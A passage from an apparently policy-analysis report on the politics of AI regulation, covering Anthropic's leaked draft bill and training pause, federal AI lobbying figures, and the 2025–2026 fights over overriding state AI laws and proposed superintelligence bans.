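Amodei conceded more in a December post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) translated in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He said Anthropic should not have presented the text as something like a finished bill, and that the clause on state laws was too broad. He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation.

Sacks's theory can't explain this draft. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would have asked for strict licences and expensive audits, but under this draft audits would have been cheap and the government would have struggled to stop anybody. The draft fits Yew and Judge's account much better, and it fits the other half of incumbent protection, in which a firm resists rules that burden it. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's explanation that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government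 can enforce them against everyone. By October 2026 the company had good reasons to fear enforcement against it.

### What Anthropic gave up

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise in writing that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to list the company as a supply-chain risk. According to Huxiu, Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract rather than drop its conditions. That was about 2 percent of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The threat was more serious than the lost contract because such a listing can scare off other companies that sell to the military. The Commerce Department also restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, and Z Finance reports that investors complained Amodei would not take advice from experienced people on either problem.

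Regulatory capture in Stigler's sense needs a friendly regulator, so Anthropic's falling-out with the administration that would have written and enforced any federal rules is some evidence against that motive. But the Pentagon dispute was about how the military could use Claude. It shows that Anthropic will lose money over a principle, but it doesn't show why the company wants AI laws.

The training delay bears more directly on safety. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay very substantial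 because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and stopped all work, six weeks would use up about half its lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during it. Lifland thinks more highly of another promise in Amodei's essay, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If kept up through the whole period of rapid progress, this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

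These estimates measure the benefit to safety, and the cost to Anthropic could be larger or smaller. Investors do not seem to have expected a large cost. Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day of the essay. But other news may have moved the price, and some shareholders may think caution is profitable.

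### What it may have gained

Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that customers occasionally do the same. He says competitors then copy the practice to win recruits back, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". Staffing figures are consistent with his account. Huxiu counts 44 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and 9 who went the other way, and says that Anthropic lost only two when Meta was offering enormous salaries. Reputation can't be the only reason, though, because people also like to join a company whose shares are about to become very valuable.

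About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts with businesses, which have more reason than the average chatbot user to care whether a supplier is careful. Anthropic has also advertised its values, in a 2026 Super Bowl commercial that mocked OpenAI's plan to carry ads. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) recalls being slow to take the company seriously as a business because it looked like a more cautious and less commercial OpenAI. Its annualized revenue then grew from $9 billion to more than $60 billion in well under a year. Caution clearly didn't prevent that growth, though most of it probably came from Claude Code, the company's popular programming tool, rather than from its reputation for caution.

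Some of Amodei's behaviour is hard to explain as marketing, and one investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. According to Z Finance, when a director suggested a campaign about AI's benefits in fields such as drug discovery, Amodei immediately refused because he thought the stakes for humanity were too high. Anthropic later ran a World Cup commercial that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. Few companies would choose to sell software by frightening people, although customers may also take the warnings as a sign of how powerful the product is.

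### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how one group can support a rule for moral reasons while another supports it for profit. Baptists in the American South wanted laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted the same laws because the closures removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians who did.

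Yandle's two groups were different people, so an observer could tell them apart, but an AI company can belong to both. Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 percent. Someone who believes that will support almost any rule that might work, including a profitable one. Whether he is sincere is therefore a separate question from whether a rule enriches his company.

The two motives lead to different positions on details, especially enforcement. Only the Baptist wants the police to arrest people who sell liquor on Sundays. The leaked draft is the best evidence of this kind about Anthropic because the company did not expect the public to read it. The draft was weaker on enforcement than what Amodei had said in June, but its approach to lawsuits counts in Anthropic's favour. According to Cimino, it left state liability law alone, whereas a self-interested company would have asked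 for protection from lawsuits in return for following the rules. Amodei's November essay also rejects such protection.

His newer proposals would be a harder test. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, tests and audits by the government or by evaluators it licenses. Each company would also have evaluators working inside it, with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block the training or release of a dangerous model, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post in the conservative magazine National Review, that the proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed in September that the industry should slow down, which could mean that they were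 alarmed too, or that a slower race would be cheaper for all the leading companies.

The waiting period offers the best way to tell the explanations apart. It would hold back the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, and give those behind them time to catch up. A company that cared only about its position would not want such a rule unless it also bound every developer close behind, including Chinese developers, whom an American law can slow only through measures such as chip controls.

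In his December post, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support all of these measures and said this would soon be clear. If the company lobbies the new Congress for the full waiting period and against a broad override of state laws, it will be hard to argue that its main motive is protection. If its lobbyists privately ask for exceptions, they will look much more like Yandle's bootleggers. Lobbying reports won't show which it did, so outsiders may have to wait for another leak to find out.

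## Federal lobbying on AI since 2020, inside and outside the technology industry

Anthropic was one of more than a thousand organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, and most of the others do not build AI models. Hospitals, record companies, retailers and power utilities hired lobbyists who worked on the issue. AI could take business from some of these organisations, and few have an AI model of their own to protect.

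### Counting the lobbyists

For the Public Citizen report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the disclosures that lobbyists filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025. They counted a lobbyist if a filing mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres or a related term such as facial recognition. About 90 percent of the lobbyists they counted for 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

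| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyists on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | 61 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | 57 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 68 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 74 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 153 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 406 |

The number of lobbyists hardly changed until 2022, then rose by 66 percent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. No major federal AI bill was close to passing that year, and Biden signed his executive order on AI only at the end of October. The rise therefore looks more like a response to the technology than to any particular legal threat.

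Some of the growth in AI lobbying was probably relabelling. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of lobbyists on AI issues grew by more than 2,200, but the total number of federal lobbyists grew by only about 1,000, so many of those counted must already have been lobbying on something else. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, as saying of anyone with a background in tech policy that "you've probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist". The search also misses people, since a lobbyist who writes "energy infrastructure" on the form may be working on data centres.

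Because one lobbyist can work for several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs, which rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 2025 pairs, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients for the rest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit, which makes tax software, with 51. The top 30 clients included Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

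Software and services companies were the largest industry group, with 1,448 pairs, or 29 percent of the corporate total. Media and entertainment came second with 434, about 100 of them from Meta and Google. Financial services came third with 382. That group includes cryptocurrency companies and credit card issuers, and its largest client was Andreessen Horowitz, with 42 lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady put banks in a separate, smaller group.

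### What a mention of AI leaves out

Counts of AI lobbyists treat someone who spends the whole year on one AI bill the same as someone who mentions AI once in a meeting about Medicare. Spending totals have a similar problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned nearly $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but this includes the whole fee on any filing that contains one of its search terms, which range from "large language model" to "smart glasses". The estimate leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists.

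If a hospital group pays a firm $90,000 for a quarter's work on Medicare payments, drug prices and AI, Bloomberg Government's method adds the full fee to the AI total. Dividing the fee evenly among the three topics, roughly as Igan and colleagues did for mortgage lenders, would add $30,000. The group might actually have spent $2,000 or $80,000 on AI lobbying.

Comparing quarters is also risky. Oprysko (2026) reports in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, 36 percent more than a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, but Bloomberg Government had earlier called its figure of $37.2 million for the last quarter of 2025 a record. The $39 million estimate and the record cannot both be right under one method, so the search terms or the list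 of firms had probably changed. The growth rates are safer to use, and they are similar (38 percent in the earlier analysis and 36 percent in the later one).

Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". That may be partly true, but their data can't show it, because filings don't record which side a client took, and the count includes lobbyists for unions asking for strict rules.

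### What the AI companies spent

The table gives total federal lobbying spending for four companies, on all subjects.

| Quarter | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $5.8 million | $1.0 million | $0.92 million | $1.9 million |
| January–March 2026 | $7.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | $1.3 million |
| April–June 2026 | $5.99 million | $1.97 million | $1.2 million | $1.25 million |

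The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and, for Nvidia's first quarter, the advocacy group Tech Oversight.

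Meta spends the most on lobbying, but its lobbyists also work on content moderation, taxes, privacy and online safety, so its total is a poor measure of its interest in AI. Its spending was about the same in spring 2026 as in summer 2025. Anthropic's nearly doubled over the same period, and the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its main lobbying topics included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

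Anthropic's increase was only partly about AI laws. During its dispute with the administration in the first half of 2026, the company hired three more outside firms, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump. Oprysko reports that Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 in the first quarter, compared with OpenAI's $330,000. Some of Anthropic's payments presumably went toward repairing relations with the government.

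Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million that quarter, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the table's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside firms reported to the companies' own totals, which should already include them. Its growth rate is probably more reliable than its total.

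Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic is an exception, since it spent more than OpenAI while asking for mandatory testing.

These lobbying sums are small for companies of this size, and small compared with some executives' political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, which is about eleven times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026.

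### Industries that AI threatens

Rights holders in music, publishing and film have the clearest complaint. Developers have trained models on their songs, books and pictures, often without permission, and the models can then produce work that competes with the originals. Bloomberg Government counts at least 41 lawsuits over this against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbying firms more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers, which collects royalties for songwriters, paid such firms more than Apple or Anthropic did. These figures exclude in-house lobbyists, so they overstate the rights holders' relative strength.

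Copyright holders are mostly asking the government not to weaken existing law. Mitch Glazier, who heads the RIAA, said it had told the White House and Congress that lower protection would mean "giving away American IP to the rest of the world". OpenAI had asked for nearly the opposite in March 2025, when it urged the government to preserve developers' freedom to train on copyrighted material. Glazier thought the administration had moved a long way toward the RIAA's position between May and December 2025, though he has an interest in presenting his own lobbying as successful.

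Fear of displacement describes the rights holders' position well, because the threat comes from the technology itself. They are also incumbents with a valuable legal right. A strong copyright rule wouldn't stop AI, but it would let them charge developers for training data. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts something like this, since a group that can collect money from a new technology has less reason to block it.

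Academic publishers started later, when the International Association of Scientific, Technical & Medical Publishers hired a Washington lobbying firm in the last quarter of 2025. Patients and professionals were then turning to chatbots for medical advice. The association's chief executive, Caroline Sutton, told Bloomberg Government that the expansion was "because of AI and where things are headed". Her comment is unusually direct evidence that publishers saw AI as disruptive, because she named the technology rather than a bill.

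Health care is harder to classify. The American Hospital Association had 28 AI lobbyists in 2025 and the drug industry's main trade group had 30, but these counts don't show whether the two groups see AI as a threat or a way to save money. AI developers are also entering health care. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* reports that Anthropic, which introduced a health care product in January 2026, had recently hired Avenue Solutions, a lobbying firm with mostly health care clients.

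Companies that sell technology to the government want contracts. More than 100 clients hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in the first quarter of 2026, and Oprysko found that many had no particular bill in mind. Some wanted introductions to the officials who buy software. Coretsu, a start-up that makes AI tools for government, paid five firms $610,000 that quarter, more than any other client except Microsoft. Other newcomers only wanted warning of what might be coming. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist whose firm represents Amazon, said that when the rules are undecided, "sitting it out is the expensive option". Neither of the two main explanations covers these clients very well, and such clients may account for a good part of the recent growth in the number lobbying on AI.

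### Nvidia and chip exports

Nvidia has a much clearer reason to lobby, because it sells the chips that most developers use to train AI models and loses customers when the government limits exports to China. It spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. One of its outside lobbying firms reported working on international trade in semiconductors. By the end of the year, the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers had dropped limits on such sales from the annual defence bill.

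Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, lobbied on the same subject in the summer of 2025. Its report listed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The two companies' lobbying reports do not show that they disagreed.

Nvidia's lobbying spending peaked at $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, then fell to $1.4 million in the fourth and about $1.3 million in each of the next two. This roughly fits a company that fought a specific rule and won. It doesn't prove that the lobbying worked, because technology executives could also speak to Trump directly, and lobbying reports don't measure the value of that access. On 10 December he met a group of them at the White House, along with the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman, and they pressed for more exports of AI chips and tools.

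Nvidia's lobbying on exports was a clear case of an incumbent protecting its business. AI made the Chinese chip market far more valuable, which gave the company more reason to lobby. Nothing in that lobbying suggests that Nvidia was afraid of AI.

### A test borrowed from climate research

For most companies the motive is less obvious, and a list of the topics they lobby on won't reveal it. In *Climate exposure drives firm political behavior*, political scientists Baehr, Bare and Heddesheimer partly solved the same problem for climate change. They used 20 years of transcripts from earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with investors, to measure each firm's exposure to climate change. They then matched these measurements to lobbying records for more than 11,000 publicly traded firms.

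They separated three kinds of exposure. A firm with opportunity exposure expects climate policy to create sales, one with regulatory exposure expects it to impose costs, and one with physical exposure expects floods, heat or storms to damage its property. They also compared each firm with others in its industry, because a rule that hurts them all equally gives no single firm much reason to act.

Firms more exposed than their competitors to climate-related opportunities or regulation were more likely to lobby on climate and spent more when they did. Exposure to the physical effects of climate change rarely led to lobbying. Firms that saw opportunities approached agencies such as the Department of Energy, while those worried about rules went to Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency. In the car industry, Ford and General Motors had more to gain from electric vehicles and supported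 policies for them, while Toyota lobbied to slow emissions standards.

An AI version could replace physical exposure with displacement, measured by how often executives talk about losing customers or prices to AI. It might estimate an equation like this:

lobbying on AI = α + β₁ × opportunity + β₂ × regulation + β₃ × displacement + industry and year effects + error,

with each exposure measured relative to the firm's competitors. If β₂ were large and β₃ close to zero, firms would be lobbying because of rules, as the incumbent protection explanation suggests. A large β₃ would be evidence for fear of displacement. The year effects would absorb the general excitement about AI, which otherwise raises both the talk and the lobbying.

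The finding on physical exposure is a reason to interpret β₃ cautiously. Executives with factories on a flood plain may be very worried and still not lobby, because no law that Congress could pass soon would prevent the flooding. Similarly, a record company can ask for stronger copyright, but a translation agency losing work to chatbots has no obvious law to ask for. A β₃ near zero would therefore show only that fear did not lead to lobbying, since executives might still have been afraid.

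Earnings calls also have a bias that matters more for AI than for climate. Executives are speaking to investors, so they have every reason to describe AI as an opportunity and say little about customers leaving. Trade associations such as the RIAA hold no earnings calls, so the method would miss some of the clearest cases.

### Influence outside the lobbying reports

Most people who work on politics for large companies are not lobbyists. Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, estimate that American companies employ about 167,000 people in policy roles, or 259,000 including regulatory compliance staff. They found about 13,000 lobbyists for the same companies. Policy staff write position papers, commission polls, follow new laws and advise on products. They generally don't speak to government officials, so they don't have to register as lobbyists.

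Hall and Sun started with the job titles in roughly 100 million LinkedIn profiles. Someone with "policy" in their title might set rules for refunds, so Hall and Sun used a language model to classify the roles described in more than 40,000 job advertisements as political or not. About 43 percent of the advertisements with "policy" in the title were for political roles, compared with 94 percent of those with "government affairs". They then gave each worker a probability based on title, industry, company size and year, and added up the probabilities, so ten people who each had a 43 percent chance of holding a policy job would count as 4.3 policy workers.

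The ratio of 13 policy workers per lobbyist is a poor guide to any single large company. The hundred largest American companies averaged about 52 policy workers and 18 lobbyists, and Meta had about 126 and 64. Drug and medical device makers top the list, partly because the estimate that includes compliance counts people who deal with drug approvals. Hall and Sun acknowledge that they don't know how policy workers spend their time. The trend is more informative. Between 2010 and 2024 the average policy team at the largest companies grew from about 40 people to nearly 70 while the number of lobbyists hardly changed, so a study based only on lobbying reports would have found almost no growth in these companies' political work.

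Lobbying disclosures also omit some work by outside advisers. Forbes Tate Partners, a large lobbying firm, helps the defence company TurbineOne with its message on AI but is not registered to lobby for the company, so neither has to disclose the fees.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy how the industry influences government. The most common answer, given by fifteen, was agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials think about, which no disclosure form covers. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These were opinions from a small group, and the number of people who mention a channel does not measure how well it works.

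Companies' press statements are not a reliable guide to their lobbying. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,917 public positions that large companies took on nine issues, including climate change and abortion but not AI, and found only a weak relationship with their lobbying. The relationship might well be stronger for AI developers, since AI rules, unlike abortion law, affect their main product.

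Public comments are a better record because they are signed and contain an argument. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite written comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They were testing a theory called information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match.

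Businesses sent more comments than any other group but supported them with less evidence. In a comment of average length, a business cited about four sources and a university about ten. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited more than individual companies, especially laws and government documents, so some companies may leave the careful legal argument to their associations.

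Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. That seems right within the limits of their method, but they counted citations, which would miss unpublished facts about a company's own products, and those may be its most persuasive material. They also think companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be meant to delay rules, but this is a guess about motive that citation counts can't support.

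Even a well-documented comment may have little effect. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they referred to comments. Other research they review found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. If the same is true for AI, companies have more influence than universities despite including fewer citations, and the reason can't be found in the comments alone.

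## The fight over overriding state AI laws

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes a ban on state AI regulation as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The companies came close to getting the ban in July 2025, but Congress had still not passed one by December 2026.

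### What fifty sets of rules cost

Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force by July 2025, and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The industry called this a patchwork. Complying with a patchwork is expensive when the laws contradict each other or require different paperwork. If every state passes the same law, a company does most of the compliance work once. If one state is stricter than the rest, a company can follow that state's rules everywhere.

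In a hypothetical example, each state's law costs a company $100,000 a year in legal fees and paperwork, regardless of the company's size. Fifty such laws would cost $5 million a year, which is half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in annual sales but only 0.01 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion.

Given these figures, a large company that wanted to hurt small rivals would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. Microsoft and Meta wanted to end it, which suggests that they cared more about what the laws would require of them than about holding back start-ups. Laws on the most powerful models, such as SB 53, mostly spare small developers, so the burden falls mainly on large ones. Helping start-ups is therefore a good reason to override laws that apply to every company, but a poor one for overriding laws on frontier models.

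A federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, as the federal minimum wage does, or a maximum that they may not exceed. Only a maximum ends the patchwork of differing state laws. Congress had no general AI rules in 2025, so blocking state laws would have left AI mostly unregulated.

### Who took which side

| Attempt | In favour | Against, or asking for more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
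| Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill, May–July 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz; White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios; Microsoft, Meta and pro-technology groups | Senate Democrats; Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson; 17 Republican governors; Steve Bannon; unions; child-safety groups | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, then an executive order, November–December 2025 | Trump, Sacks, Republican leaders in Congress, technology lobbyists | Hawley, Paul and Bannon; Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders; Democratic governor Gavin Newsom; progressive Democrats | Leaders dropped the clause; Trump signed an order |
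| Great American AI Act, a draft bill of June 2026 | Three House members from each party; the trade group NetChoice, in part | AI safety groups, unions, consumer groups, other House Democrats | Opposition from several directions at once |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Trump, Sacks and six companies | Dario Amodei, who signed but wanted more; Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who wanted a ban on superintelligence | Voluntary promises; state laws unchanged |

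The names for 2025 come mostly from The Texas Tribune (2025), Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* and UnHerd (2025).

### Ninety-nine votes to one

The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed the moratorium in 2024. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, an article in The Verge, Nguyen describes how Cruz raised it at a Senate hearing and House Republicans then put it into the budget bill that contained much of Trump's programme. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill, but on 3 June she said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and threatened to vote against the final version.

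A budget bill can pass the Senate with 50 votes instead of the usual 60, but everything in it must directly affect the budget. An outright ban on state AI laws did not, so Cruz instead required states to stop regulating AI if they wanted money from a $500 million AI fund. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that the wording also endangered $42 billion for broadband. This gave Republicans a practical reason to object, and Axios (2025) reported that some were worried about both the broadband grants and their own states' AI laws.

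Blackburn represents Tennessee, where the ELVIS Act restricts AI copies of musicians' voices. She led the Republican opposition to the moratorium until Sunday 29 June, when she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she hoped the deal would help her bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, 130 organisations warned that this wording still threatened state laws protecting children. Cruz would not remove the wording, and on Monday night Blackburn joined Cantwell in filing an amendment to delete the whole moratorium provision.

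Bannon, who hosts a popular podcast, claimed much of the credit. He and the lawyer Mike Davis had spent the day telling listeners to call their senators, and Davis counted 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people. Republican staffers and lobbyists told Nguyen that this campaign decided the vote, but Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. The flaw in the text was reason enough for her to leave the deal, so the calls probably had more effect on other Republicans.

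Trump's public silence also let Republicans vote against the moratorium safely. Many feared a primary challenge if they opposed his priorities. Cruz said that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", according to WPLN, a Nashville radio station. Lobbyists expected him to endorse it publicly overnight, while Davis was urging the White House to keep quiet.

The 99 to 1 result exaggerates how many senators objected to the idea. The 47 Democrats, Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Susan Collins of Maine made up 51 votes, enough to delete the moratorium. Once it was certain to lose, other Republicans had little reason to go on record supporting it, and even Cruz voted to delete it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep it. Fifty-two Republicans voted to delete the moratorium, but the number who had openly fought it was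 closer to five.

### An executive order instead of a law

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members of their own party resisted, and party leaders gave up.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order set up a task force to challenge them in court and restricted some federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that did not comply, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also called for a national standard to override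 state laws, with exceptions that the law firm Moore & Van Allen says include child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The child safety exception addressed Blackburn's main objection.

The White House said the order would spare companies the cost of complying with many different state laws. Public Notice's *The tech industry will come to regret its embrace of Trump*, a hostile commentary, notes that the order names Sacks six times and quotes a New York Times finding that he had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Sacks stood to gain from light regulation, which is a good reason to worry about a conflict of interest. But his investments don't establish what he believes, because many technology founders also oppose rules on industries in which they own nothing.

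### Federal rules as the price of preemption

Supporters of preemption had a harder task in 2026 because more people on the right wanted federal rules. In May, technology billionaires talked Trump out of an AI oversight order he was about to sign, Fortune (2026) reported. That week, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had asked him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. On 2 June, Trump signed an order allowing federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to Newsday (2026).

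Two days later, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. In return, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and auditors licensed by a federal agency would have checked them twice a year. A developer that broke the safety requirements could have owed $1 million for each day of violation.

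The draft offered supporters of regulation much more than the 2025 moratorium, which contained no federal safety rules, but it still satisfied few people. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a minimum standard into a maximum and would be a "generational mistake". House Democrats, unions and consumer groups rejected it within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). NetChoice, which represents technology companies, supported the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". A company mainly worried about fifty different sets of state rules should have been willing to accept one national audit, so NetChoice's objection suggests that at least some of its members also disliked the content of the rules.

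OpenAI asked for a similar exchange that month, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill later proposed one with weaker enforcement. By September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that legislation might not come quickly.

### Republicans against Republicans, Democrats against Democrats

In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders (2026) argues that AI has split both parties' leaders and donors. He lists Sacks, Andreessen, Musk and Vice President JD Vance among the Republicans who favour AI, and Hawley, Bannon and Blackburn among those who oppose it. He lists Reid Hoffman and Newsom among the Democrats who favour it, and Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren among those who oppose it. He says the split describes politicians and donors better than voters, who ranked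 AI well below inflation and health care.

A politician's view of AI doesn't always predict their view on overriding state AI laws. Newsom is on the side that favours AI, yet he signed SB 53 and opposed the attempt to block state laws. Blackburn is on the other side, but for about a day she supported a five-year moratorium on such laws.

The Republican critics also object for different reasons. Governors such as Huckabee Sanders spoke mostly about states' rights. Texas state senator Angela Paxton objected because the moratorium would have stopped the state from enforcing laws it had just passed, including protections against AI-generated child pornography. According to Salon (2025), Bannon and others in his part of the right fear the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself beyond anyone's control.

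Jobs came up more often as AI improved. *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, an essay in the conservative journal *The New Atlantis*, recalls an investor who predicted that AI would create a flood of small businesses. When the essayist asked what kind, the investor eventually said they would be AI replacements for call centres. The essayist asks what a single mother who loses her call-centre job is supposed to do in the meantime. Sanders makes much the same argument from the left. Saunders separates this concern about work from that of Democrats who mainly object to the size and power of technology companies and would use antitrust law against them.

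Democrats looked united in 2025 because the moratorium offered them nothing in return. Their division became visible once preemption was combined with federal rules, a deal that Trahan and two other Democrats were prepared to accept. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had also set up an AI commission that Public Notice calls "stocked with friends of the industry".

Sanders and Casar went furthest in the other direction when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argues that the list of traits is broad enough to cover models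 already on sale. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

A ban already had support on the right. In March, the Pro-Human AI Declaration called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), a blog post, lists Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the declaration's backers. Unions and religious conservatives could agree on a ban more easily than on a detailed law, which would have forced them to choose between their different reasons for wanting one.

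### Who changed their minds

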